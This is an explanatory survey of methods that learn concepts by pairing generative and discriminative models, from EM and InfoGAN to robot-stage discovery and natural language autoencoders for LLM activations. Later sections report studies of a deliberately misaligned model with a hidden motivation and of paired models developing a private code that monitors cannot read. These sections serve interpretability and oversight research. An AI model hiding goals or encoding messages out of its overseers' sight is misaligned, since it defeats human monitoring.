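### A bad start

Suppose the program starts by splitting the items on their third feature, into {1, 3, 4, 6} and {2, 5}. The first two features have a frequency of 1/2 in both groups, so they don't favor either group. The third feature is always 1 in one group and always 0 in the other, so every item is already in the likelier group. The process stops immediately with 0.92 bits summed over features, less than half of what is possible.

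Less contrived starts can also fail. Of the ten ways to divide the six items into two groups of three, six lead to the 2-bit solution and four stop at 1.17 bits. Those four fail because a frequency of exactly 0 or 1 makes some moves look impossible when they are only unlikely. Adding one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" to every count fixes all four. It does not fix the split on the third feature, because there the two groups are the same in every other respect.

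The standard remedy is to run the search from many starting points and keep the result with the highest score. The scores are comparable because H(X) is the same for every run on the same data.

### Expectation-maximisation and wake-sleep

Barber and Agakov describe their algorithm as analogous to expectation-maximisation (EM), the standard way to fit a statistical model with hidden variables. EM also takes turns. Its E step works out how likely each item is to belong to each group, and its M step refits the groups. Neal and Hinton (1998), in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, showed that both steps maximise one function, so EM is coordinate ascent as well. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford write out that function, which in the notation used here is

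F = E[log₂ p(x, c)] + H(C | X)

= E[log₂ p(x | c)] − E[D( q(c | x) ‖ p(c) )]

The first term on the second line also appears in the bound. The second penalizes assignments for departing from the overall group sizes. Once the M step has fitted p(c), this penalty equals I(C;X), the information that the assignments carry about the items. The information bottleneck objective includes a similar penalty.

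EM can split an item between groups. After the first fit in the six-item example, it would assign 80% of item 3 to the first group and leave 20% in the second, whereas maximising the bound moves the whole item to the first group. Splitting items makes EM less likely to make an early mistake permanent.

The penalty also means that EM does not optimise for informative concepts. If the generative model can match the contents of every group perfectly, F equals −H(X) whatever the groups are, so a concept that carries 3 bits scores the same as one that carries none. *The principles of adaptation in organisms and machines I* (Shimazaki, 2019) interprets fitting a generative model as maximising information about the world. This describes the six-item example well, because the generative model there is too weak to fit the data without a good concept, but it is much less true of a large neural network.

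Wake-sleep training looks similar but lacks the guarantee. *The "Wake-Sleep" Algorithm for Unsupervised Neural Networks* (Hinton, Dayan and colleagues, 1995) trains a generative and a discriminative network in alternating phases. In the wake phase, the discriminative network assigns hidden variables to real data, and the generative network learns to reproduce the data from them. In the sleep phase, the generative network generates items, and the discriminative network learns to recover the hidden variables that produced them.

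The two phases optimise different objectives. The wake phase's objective would require the discriminative network to minimise D(q ‖ p), but the sleep phase minimises D(p ‖ q), as *Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (2014) explains. The sleep phase also averages over samples from the generative model instead of real data, as *Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow* (2018) stresses. Early in training these samples look nothing like the data, so the discriminative network learns from unrepresentative examples. One phase can undo some of the other's progress, and wake-sleep has no guarantee of reaching a maximum of the likelihood (*Generative Flow Networks* (2025) contrasts it with EM on this point).

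### InfoGAN

In 2016 the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a judge, which is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. (GAN papers call the judge a discriminator, but it isn't a discriminative model in the sense used here, because it infers whether an image is real, not which concept it belongs to.) The random numbers usually have no individual meaning, but *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan et al., 2016) used the discriminative version of the bound to give meaning to some of them.

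They reserved a few of the generator's inputs as a code. For handwritten digits, the code was a number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, plus two continuous values; another 62 inputs remained pure noise. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. The program draws a code and some noise at random, and the generator makes an image from them.
2. A discriminative network looks at the image and guesses the code.
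3. The program adjusts both networks to make the correct guess more probable, which raises H(C) + E[log q(c | x)].
4. The program also trains the judge on real and generated images, and adjusts the generator to fool it.

H(C) is constant because the designer fixes how often each code occurs. The discriminative network shares most of its layers with the judge, so it adds almost no computation. A weight λ balances the information against realism, and Chen and colleagues found that λ = 1 was sufficient for discrete codes.

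InfoGAN differs from wake-sleep in step 3. Wake-sleep also updates the discriminative network on generated images, in its sleep phase, but InfoGAN updates the generator on those images as well, to make the code easier to read from them. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest the name "sleep-sleep".

On the digits, the bound quickly reached its maximum of 2.30 nats (3.32 bits), the entropy of ten equally likely codes. The images from an ordinary GAN with the same inputs carried almost no information about the code, because the GAN could fool the discriminator equally well while ignoring it. Chen and colleagues point out that, in general, it is easy to build "perfect generative models with arbitrarily bad representations".

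Any ten recognisably different sets of images would reach the maximum score, so it doesn't show that the codes stand for digits. Better evidence comes from a test on real images, in which Chen and colleagues matched each code to a digit and used the discriminative network as a classifier. It got only 5% of the digits wrong. The two continuous codes controlled the slant and width of the strokes. On 200,000 photographs of celebrities, some of the codes corresponded to glasses, hairstyle, emotion and the direction of the face.

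The digit result is striking for a system trained without labels, but it helped that the designers knew there were ten classes, all about equally common. The results on 3D faces and chairs are weaker evidence, because Chen and colleagues showed whichever of five runs most resembled earlier, supervised results and used separate training settings for different features. A user who doesn't know what to look for can't choose among runs this way. Researchers have since trained networks of this type on speech and whale sounds.

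### InfoCon

*InfoCon* (Liu, Luo and Yang, 2024) applies the two directions to robot demonstrations. A demonstration is a sequence of states and actions, such as a robot arm picking up a cube and putting it on another. The aim is to divide each demonstration into meaningful stages without human labels.

InfoCon has a codebook of up to ten concepts, each a learned vector. A network reads the demonstration up to a given moment and assigns that moment to the most similar concept. Consecutive moments with the same concept form a stage, and the last moment of a stage is its key state. Three losses train the system:

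- The generative loss is the squared error in predicting the key state from the current state and the concept. If the concept is "grasp the cube", the network should be able to predict what the scene will look like once the gripper has the cube.
- The discriminative loss is the error in telling whether a state belongs to a concept's stage. A scoring function for each concept should give high scores inside the stage and low scores outside it.
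- The action loss is the error in predicting the robot's next action from the direction in which that score rises fastest, since a good action should make progress towards the goal.

The program minimises all three together, with a fourth term that rewards confident assignments, instead of strictly taking turns. This gives up the guarantee of the six-item example. There the thing to predict was fixed, while here the key states move whenever the assignments change. The information that a concept gives about the key state is

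I(C; key state | state) = H(key state | state) − H(key state | state, C)

Lowering the prediction error reduces only the last term. If the concept changed at every moment, each state would be its own key state and the prediction would be perfect, but the concept would carry no information about the key state. The other losses and an encoding that makes neighbouring moments look alike discourage such frequent changes.

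The moving target causes trouble early in training, when the key states are mostly wrong and the generative loss trains the networks to predict them. Liu and colleagues therefore leave that loss off at first. They suggest a few epochs in the main text, but report in the appendix that they waited until halfway through training.

Liu and colleagues tested the concepts by training a robot controller to predict the key states along with its actions. The four simulated tasks, each with 500 training demonstrations, were moving a cube to a target, stacking one cube on another, turning a faucet and inserting a peg into a hole. The table gives the percentage of successes in environments not used in training.

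| Source of key states | Move cube | Stack cubes | Faucet, known type | Faucet, new type | Insert peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 70.0 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 31.0 | 16.8 |
| InfoCon | 81.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| InfoCon, generative loss only | 61.0 | 25.0 | 31.0 | 19.8 | 5.5 |
| InfoCon, discriminative and action losses only | 62.0 | 23.0 | 43.0 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| AWE | 78.0 | 18.0 | 50.0 | 14.5 | 4.3 |
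| Final state only | 60.0 | 4.0 | 46.0 | 21.0 | 5.3 |

AWE is a rival method that divides the robot's path into nearly straight pieces.

InfoCon matches the human labels on stacking and peg insertion, beats them on moving a cube, and does clearly worse on new types of faucet. The one-point lead on stacking is not meaningful, because Liu and colleagues evaluated that task on 100 demonstrations and one point is a single success. When they increased the training data from 500 demonstrations to 800, success at stacking fell from 47% to 43%, which suggests that differences of a few points are noise. The 13-point gap on new faucets is less likely to be noise. On those faucets, using only the final state of each demonstration worked slightly better than InfoCon.

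The best evidence for combining the two directions comes from ablations in which Liu and colleagues removed one side of the objective at a time. With either side alone, the system achieves about half of the full system's success at stacking and less than two thirds of it at peg insertion. New faucets are again the exception, since neither removal hurts performance on them.

### Does InfoCon find the stages that people see?

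Liu and colleagues also compared the method's key states with those that people marked. For each human-marked key state, they counted the time steps until the method's next key state. The sum of these counts is their Human Intuition Score, and lower scores are closer to the human labels.

| | Move cube | Stack cubes | Turn faucet | Insert peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoCon | 2.60 | 8.98 | 18.03 | 9.05 |
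| InfoCon, generative loss only | 11.15 | 23.11 | 38.79 | 37.11 |
| InfoCon, discriminative and action losses only | 3.40 | 6.06 | 28.55 | 11.05 |
| AWE | 0.003 | 2.49 | 14.72 | 9.25 |
| Language and image models | 57.51 | 93.19 | 84.39 | 164.29 |

In the last row, a language model lists the stages of the task and an image model finds the matching frames.

By this score, the discriminative side does more to make the concepts resemble human stages, since removing the generative loss reduces the resemblance only slightly and improves it on stacking. AWE is closer to the human labels than InfoCon on three of the four tasks, but its key states produce worse controllers on all four. Liu and colleagues conclude that useful concepts may not match the ones people would choose.

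That may be true, but this score can't establish it. A method that marks every time step as a key state gets a perfect score of zero, because there is never a delay between the person's mark and the method's. Adding a key state can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, although Liu and colleagues say that the number of key states doesn't affect it. The score also gives no credit for a mark one step before the person's, and instead counts the delay until the method's next mark.

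Even meaningless marks can score well. In a 200-step demonstration, placing a mark every 20 steps gives an average wait of 9.5 steps from a human key state to the next mark. An evaluation that uses this kind of score should compare it with the score for the same number of evenly spaced marks. It should also measure the distance from each of the method's marks to the nearest human one, which penalises extra marks.

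Liu and colleagues also tried to name the concepts for the peg task by describing eight of the ten key states, from "the gripper is positioned above the peg" to "the peg is fully inserted". Human labellers had marked only three stages, so InfoCon seems to make finer distinctions. But the names don't match the concepts closely. The concept named "the peg is grasped" appeared in only 46.7% of the demonstrations, although a robot can't insert a peg without grasping it.

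### HiMaCon

*HiMaCon* (2025), a later system by some of the same researchers, changes InfoCon in three ways. First, it replaces the codebook with a continuous vector for each moment, so the number of concepts is no longer limited to ten or thirty entries. Second, it finds stages at many scales by grouping consecutive moments whose vectors are within a distance ε of one another. A small ε gives short stages, such as pulling a drawer open, and a large one gives whole phases of the task. During training, it picks ε at random and predicts how the corresponding stage will end. Third, it hides some of the robot's inputs (two cameras and the readings of its own position) and reconstructs all of them from the concept and the inputs still visible.

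InfoCon's scoring function is gone. A discriminative model still infers the concept from the data, but all the training pressure now comes from prediction.

On 90 simulated household tasks, controllers succeeded more often with HiMaCon's concepts than with InfoCon's. With one type of controller, the success rate was 74.8% using HiMaCon's concepts, 66.5% using InfoCon's and 46.6% using none. With another type, the rates were 89.6%, 78.2% and 75.1%. HiMaCon also did better on longer tasks and in a new environment. Both of its losses contribute, since either loss alone gave only 80% to 83% with the second controller.

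The explanation for the cross-camera loss is less convincing. The stated aim is to maximise the information that the inputs carry about one another once the concept is known, but a concept that accounts for the dependence between inputs reduces that information. In the example of the four kinds, "has wings" always equals "has feathers". Once the split by wings is known, neither feature adds any information about the other. If only the split by sex is known, each feature still carries a full bit about the other, so the split by sex would score higher on the stated aim. The loss that the program actually minimises depends only on how good the reconstructions are, which may be why it works anyway.

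To compare the vectors with human concepts, the researchers divided three tasks into stages such as "reach the top drawer" and measured how similar the vectors were within and between stages. Vectors from the same stage were the most similar. This is encouraging, and the stages recurred across tasks, but part of the similarity probably comes from closeness in time alone, since each stage consists of neighbouring moments, which look alike.

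### How training goes wrong

The worst failure is collapse, in which every item gets the same concept. This can easily happen early in training, when the concepts carry no useful information and the generative model does better by ignoring them. The discriminative model then gains nothing by distinguishing items, so the generative model continues to ignore the concepts. Without pretraining, InfoCon used between 1.5 and 2.5 of its ten concepts on average, depending on the task. When Liu and colleagues first trained it for 10,000 steps to reconstruct states from their concepts, it used between 4.5 and 7.5.

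Counting the concepts in use can miss a collapse. If one concept covers 91% of the items and nine others cover 1% each, all ten are in use, but H(C) is only 0.72 bits. The effective number of concepts, 2^H(C), is a better measure to track, and here it is about 1.6.

InfoGAN can't collapse in this way because the designer fixes how often each code occurs. Its generator can still ignore the code, and then the bound stays near zero and the discriminative network predicts the code no better than chance. In any of these systems, we can test directly whether the generative model uses the concept by changing only the concept and checking whether the model's output changes.

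Unused concepts are a less serious problem. In InfoCon's peg task, two of the ten concepts appeared in 1.9% and 3.9% of the demonstrations, and Liu and colleagues dismissed them as probable noise. A designer who deliberately provides too many concepts should expect some to stay empty. Empty concepts are a warning sign when the others are obviously too coarse, for example when one concept covers both grasping and lifting. An unused concept also tends to stay unused if the program updates each concept from the items assigned to it, because an unused concept has no items.

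The hardest failure to notice is an early mistake that the two models reinforce. The discriminative model sorts items badly, the generative model learns to describe the bad groups, and the bad sorting then fits those descriptions. The score from a single run doesn't reveal the problem, because it rises and levels off as it would in a successful run. The split on the third feature was an extreme case, in which the models agreed perfectly from the start.

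When runs from different starting points produce different groups, comparing their scores shows why. If one run scores much higher, the others got stuck. If the scores are about the same, the objective doesn't distinguish between the groupings, so more training won't help and the designer has to change the objective.

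## Learning concepts that are written in words

Most of the systems described so far learn a concept as a group number or a vector, and someone then has to work out what it means. That interpretation can be wrong even when the concepts are useful, as with InfoCon, whose concepts didn't closely match their names.

A designer can put such a system's concepts into words in three ways. The simplest is to train the system first and then name each concept it learned. Another is to search only concepts already written as yes/no statements, or predicates, such as "discusses the U.S. election". The third is to use a whole passage of text as the concept, by having one model describe an item and another rebuild the item from that description.

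Naming a concept takes little compute, but the name may fit the concept badly. Predicates are readable from the start, but a language model has to check every candidate against every item. A passage of text can express far more than a short list of predicates, but this approach requires training two language models, and their descriptions can be informative but false.

### Naming a concept after training

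The traditional way to name a cluster of texts is to list its most characteristic words. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Explaining Datasets in Words* that a reader may learn little from such a list. When they clustered mathematics problems, one cluster's characteristic words were "asy, draw, axis, operatorname, tabular". A similar analysis of messages to ChatGPT produced the topic "ar prompt description detailed", and they had to read the messages to find out that people were asking for prompts to give to an image generator.

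Language models write better names for concepts, but they can't help when a concept has no clear description in words. Researchers face this problem with sparse autoencoders, which express a language model's internal state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct the state accurately from few directions, whether or not those directions mean anything to a person. A person or a language model then looks at the inputs that activate a direction most strongly and writes a label. Researchers usually test the label by how well it predicts where the direction will be active in other text. Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a label can pass this test by describing something that is merely correlated with the direction. Such a label may fail when the data change.

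*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to write a label directly from a direction, without example inputs. The model can then label new directions without further training. This should reduce the work of labeling, but the concepts are still learned before they are labeled.

A name also defines a new concept, which may sort the items differently. Suppose a cluster contains half of all reviews and someone names it "complaints". If 90% of the reviews inside the cluster are complaints and 10% of those outside it are, knowing whether a review is a complaint gives only 0.531 bits of information about whether it is in the cluster, out of a possible 1 bit. Anyone who names concepts after training should therefore re-sort the items using only the names and recompute the score.

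### Predicates as parameters

Zhong and colleagues avoid this gap by making the predicate part of the model. A language model reads a text x and answers whether a predicate φ is true of it, which gives φ(x) = 1 or 0. Several predicates and their weights then define a probability for every text in the collection:

p(x | φ, w) ∝ exp[ Σₖ wₖ φₖ(x) ]

For example, a weight of −5 on "is in English" and a weight of 3 on "is sports-related" make non-English sports texts the most probable. The same formula can describe clusters, trends over time or the differences between labelled classes.

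In clustering, if a predicate is true of n texts, its cluster gives each of them a probability of 1/n. A text that fits several predicates goes to the cluster whose predicate is true of the fewest texts, because that cluster gives it the highest probability. A text that fits none goes to a background cluster containing all N texts in the collection.

Zhong and colleagues describe the search as maximising likelihood. It also maximises the generative version of the variational bound, although that reading is an interpretation. With N equally likely texts, H(X) is log₂ N, so the bound is

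H(X) + E[log₂ p(x | c)] = average of log₂(N / n)

In a collection of 1,000 reviews, "is a complaint" might be true of 500, each of which contributes 1 bit to the score. "Praises the staff" might be true of another 250, which contribute 2 bits each, and the remaining 250 contribute nothing. The score is the average over all 1,000 reviews, which is 1 bit. If "praises the staff" were also true of 250 of the complaints, it would be true of 500 reviews and the average would fall to 0.75 bits. The score is therefore higher when predicates are specific and cover much of the collection without overlapping.

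Restricting the search to predicates makes the result readable but does not ensure that it is relevant. "Has an even number of characters" would still score as well as "is a complaint" if each were true of half the reviews. In this method, relevance comes from how the program looks for candidates.

### How the search works

A program can't adjust a sentence by small steps as it can adjust a number. Zhong and colleagues therefore give each predicate a continuous stand-in. They represent every text by an embedding, a list of numbers from a neural network that gives similar texts similar lists. The stand-in is a list of the same length, and its dot product with a text's embedding approximates the yes/no answer. The search then goes as follows:

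1. Each stand-in starts as the embedding of a random text. The program alternates between assigning texts to clusters and adjusting the stand-ins to fit the assignments.
2. It sorts a sample of texts by their similarity to a stand-in. A language model reads the sorted list and proposes predicates that describe the texts with high similarity.
3. Another language model checks the proposed predicates against the texts. The program keeps the five whose answers correlate best with the stand-in, and starts with the best of them.
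4. The program reassigns the texts using the written predicates and finds the least useful one, meaning the one whose removal would hurt the fit least. It fits a new stand-in for that predicate while holding the others fixed, obtains five new candidates in the same way and adopts the one that fits best.

The method then repeats step 4, ten times in the main experiments. Zhong and colleagues tested it on collections for which they knew the right predicates, such as news articles with topic labels. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine the share of selected texts that are correct with the share of correct texts that the predicate selects. A perfect score is 1.

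| | Clustering | Trends over time | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a language model for predicates directly | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Stand-ins, but no repeated refinement | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Refinement with random candidates, no stand-ins | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Full method | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Both parts clearly help, though the stand-ins made no difference on the easiest clustering task. That task had only four topics, so a few random guesses were presumably enough. In another ablation, Zhong and colleagues replaced the embeddings with codes that contained no information about which texts are similar, and the clustering score fell from 0.64 to 0.50. Shuffling the order of the texts reduced the score for trends from 0.64 to 0.47, so the method uses their timing.

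Requiring readable descriptions barely reduced accuracy in this comparison. K-means, a standard clustering method that produces no descriptions, averaged 0.65. GoalEx, an earlier method designed to produce clusters with descriptions, averaged 0.62, but the newer method's lead over GoalEx comes entirely from one of the five collections, a set of legislative bills.

The predicates' wording was less accurate than their sorting of the texts. A language model rated each learned predicate as equivalent to the correct one (1), related to it (0.5) or irrelevant (0), and the average for clustering was 0.57. In one collection, the program found "sports" where the correct predicate was "athlete". The two differ in meaning but selected nearly the same texts, with an F1 score of 0.98. A score that depends only on how a predicate sorts the collection can't distinguish them. A person could, as could a score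 computed on new data that included articles about stadiums.

Checking which predicates apply to which texts takes the most computation. To sort 1,024 ChatGPT conversations, Zhong and colleagues tried about 100 predicates, which took roughly 100,000 calls to a language model. They suggest training a small model just for this job. Some predicates were also redundant, and some subcategories didn't belong to their parent category. Errors in the checking model's answers are a less visible risk. The program relies on those answers, so if the model applies "is sarcastic" incorrectly, the learned concept will differ from what people mean by sarcasm.

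The user can steer the search by telling the proposing model what kind of concept to look for. When Zhong and colleagues asked for clusters of mathematics problems "based on the type of skills required to solve them", the method recovered all five labelled areas of the subject. This helps users who know what kind of concept they want, but it is also another way the result depends on who sets up the search.

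### Natural language autoencoders

A few yes/no predicates can't describe an item in much detail. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use whole passages instead. Their data items are activations, the long lists of numbers that represent a language model's internal state at a given point in a text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both built from copies of the model under study:

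- The verbaliser receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description of it.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and predicts the activation.

In the terms of the previous section, the text is the concept, the verbaliser is the discriminative model and the reconstructor is the generative model. Training minimises the squared error

L = E ‖a − R(z)‖²

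where a is an activation, z is a description that the verbaliser wrote for it and R(z) is the reconstructor's prediction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖a − ā‖²

Here ā is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

Plain copies of the model didn't train well because the verbaliser had never received an activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarised the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the summary. Claude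 never saw the activations, so the summaries were guesses based on the text. The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

In the main stage of training, the program draws a batch of activations and the verbaliser writes descriptions of them. Two updates then happen simultaneously:

- The reconstructor takes one step of ordinary regression, which moves its predictions towards the original activations.
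- The verbaliser takes a step of reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with a low reconstruction error more likely. It needs reinforcement learning because the error can't pass back through a choice of words.

Each verbaliser update holds the reconstructor fixed and uses it to score the verbaliser's text. A KL penalty also discourages the verbaliser from moving far from its earlier way of writing. Apart from that penalty and some adjustments to the reward, the verbaliser and reconstructor updates are meant to reduce the same loss, unlike the two phases of wake-sleep. But because the updates are noisy and simultaneous, a given step isn't guaranteed to reduce it.

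The FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8, growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Running the trained verbaliser also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation.

### Squared error as a bound on information

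The loss looks like a measure of copying accuracy but, as with other autoencoders, it also gives a variational bound on the information that the text carries about the activation. If the generative model is a bell curve centred on the reconstructor's prediction, with the same fixed width σ in every direction, the bound is

I(A;Z) ≥ H(A) − k − L / (2σ² ln 2)

where k depends only on σ and the number of dimensions. Neither H(A) nor k changes during training, so reducing L raises the bound. (The activations are scaled to length one, which leaves H(A) without a finite value. Adding a little random noise to each target activation fixes this and changes the loss only by a constant.) Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present L simply as reconstruction error, so this reading is an interpretation.

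Mutual information depends on which descriptions go with which activations, not on what the words mean. If the verbaliser swapped "complaint" and "praise" in every description and the reconstructor learned the swap, the text would carry exactly as much information as before, even though every description of a complaint would be false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the objective makes the text readable or requires it to relate to the meaning of the activation. They rely on the warm start and the KL penalty for both. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up.

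### What the descriptions reveal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions become more useful as the FVE rises. They chose five settings in which they could anticipate what an activation would contain, such as a user's occupation when the context implied it. They trained NLAs for three Claude models, and the descriptions generally became more informative with training, though some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on one classification task rose only from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are mainly useful for comparing stages of training.

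Editing a description gives more direct evidence that the description relates to what the model does. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to end the second with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description's references to rabbits into references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and mostly chose "mouse" or "house", although the edit worked only about half the time and some lines were odd.

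The descriptions also help people find things they weren't looking for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarises a test in which an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides the best evidence that natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions contain more than a summary of the input. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge a blog author's age, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when it was given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it was given the documents.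 The activations apparently held information that the model used for prediction but couldn't report when asked.

Forcing information through words still loses a lot of it. Chalnev independently developed a similar system, described in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, and compared its descriptions with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations. The probes did better on every classification task. Using activations at the last word of a text, they classified sentiment as positive or negative with 88.5% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for a language model that read the descriptions. For sums with two-digit answers, a probe found the first digit every time, while the descriptions contained it in 52% of cases and never gave the full answer. A probe is therefore the better choice for someone who already knows which question to ask, but text is more useful when the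 question is unknown.

Chalnev also warns that the verbaliser might infer the original problem from the activation and solve it while writing. A reader would then wrongly conclude that the model that produced the activation had already found the answer.

### How many of the claims are true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a second language model to split each description into claims and check them against the input text, since nobody can check most claims about a model's internal state. False claims were common, and their frequency stayed roughly flat throughout training even though the reconstructions kept improving.

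Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the description named a closely related chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The reconstructor might therefore help detect false claims, but the pattern was too noisy to judge individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and repeated points, and confirming anything important by another method.

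### Starting from false descriptions

If the objective doesn't depend on whether the descriptions are true, their accuracy has to come largely from the warm start. In summer 2026, researchers tested this by changing what Claude wrote for the warm start and keeping the rest of the training the same. They used Anthropic's released code and the open model Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 documents instead of the usual 100,000.

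Two experiments put irrelevant material in the warm-start descriptions. In one, every description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to add the sentence reliably, but reinforcement learning removed it in fewer than 100 of about 780 iterations. In the other, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, often through metaphors. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 200. At the end, two in 1,000 descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and neither expressed affection for it.

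An information objective should discourage sentences that appear in every description. Such a sentence has zero entropy, so it gives no information about the activation, and it uses up part of the description's 150-token limit.

In the third experiment, the researchers told Claude to identify the important features of each text and then write something related but false. Asked about an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts. The researchers call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, because they couldn't know whether it was true of the model's internal processing.

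| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after all training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after all training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The system that started from false descriptions reached almost the same reconstruction score as the normal system, although more than 99% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made that system's descriptions very slightly more plausible, but it made the normal system's descriptions considerably less plausible while improving reconstruction.

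One of the researchers' two explanations is that a few true fragments account for most of the result. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to make everything false. Earlier work had also found that the final paragraph of a description, which covers the last token, matters far more than the others. An NLA trained on only that final paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67.

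The other explanation is that the false claims were not random. A text about exercise may lead to one kind of false claim and a text about baking to another, so the reconstructor can learn to infer the real subject from the false claims. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

The study used one small, fairly old model and little training data, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger systems. The NLA for Opus 4.6 produces much more truthful descriptions. About 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, as were 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Different judges assessed the two systems, so the comparison is rough. The Opus NLA also had a lower FVE (0.61), which is further evidence that a better reconstruction doesn't mean a more truthful description.

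### Text that carries information and text that is true

Šekrst and Geld point out that a sentence can identify an activation without explaining what it does. Chalnev's descriptions, for example, picked out the right activation from a pool of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Yet when a text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description at one point had Sarah giving away marbles.

The predicates of Zhong and colleagues have a safeguard that NLAs lack. A language model checks whether a predicate such as "discusses the U.S. election" is true of each text, and the predicate's score depends only on those answers. An NLA description's score depends on how well the reconstructor can rebuild the input from it. Because the reconstructor is trained alongside the verbaliser, a description could score well without being true.

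Two such models could develop a private code. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for such codes in small artificial worlds where the true contents of every activation were known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims still worked, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

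The evidence from real language models is more reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also found that rewording by an outside model usually did little damage to the reconstruction, but that reordering the same words did damage it. In 5% of cases, a rewording that kept the meaning still moved the reconstruction more than a quarter of the way towards the description of a different activation. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text, with occasional exceptions. Paraphrase tests can't detect false statements, however, because a false statement is still false after it is reworded or translated.

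Researchers disagree about how much the false details matter to the reconstruction. Dingeto changed specific claims one at a time in descriptions from a released Qwen2.5-7B system, and found that only about 2% of 1,517 claims had a noticeable effect. He concludes that the score depends on the general gist. A forum post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, reports contrary evidence. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in each description with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, although about 90% of the originals were false. Rewriting the topics and styles while keeping those specifics lowered it by only 0.072.

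The two results can probably both be right. Many changes that are too small to notice individually can add up to a large one, and Dingeto calls his 2% a lower bound because the test has low sensitivity. Names also indicate what a text is about, so replacing "Bing Maps" and "Redmond" with a payment company and "Austin" removes most of the evidence that the subject is maps and Microsoft. A false name can thus help the reconstructor identify the subject while misleading a person.

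### Rewarding truth as well as information

If many descriptions carry the same information, a designer can add a reward that favours the true ones. In the forum post's experiment, the verbaliser was rewarded for each name or number that appeared in the source text. Over 800 further training steps, the share of such details that were correct rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. The experiment tested only one model, and the reward counts only exact matches, so it doesn't measure whether what the description says about a name is true. Still, the earlier false names were evidently not necessary for the reconstruction.

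Bazzani and Mossing used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Applying this reward for the last 50 iterations of training made the claims substantially more accurate, with little harm to results on most of their other tests. Applying it throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a text announcing an event by Cornell's Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the one trained with the reward throughout wrote "likely university setting". The second description is true but less informative, so a truth reward needs to give credit for specific claims as well as penalise false ones.

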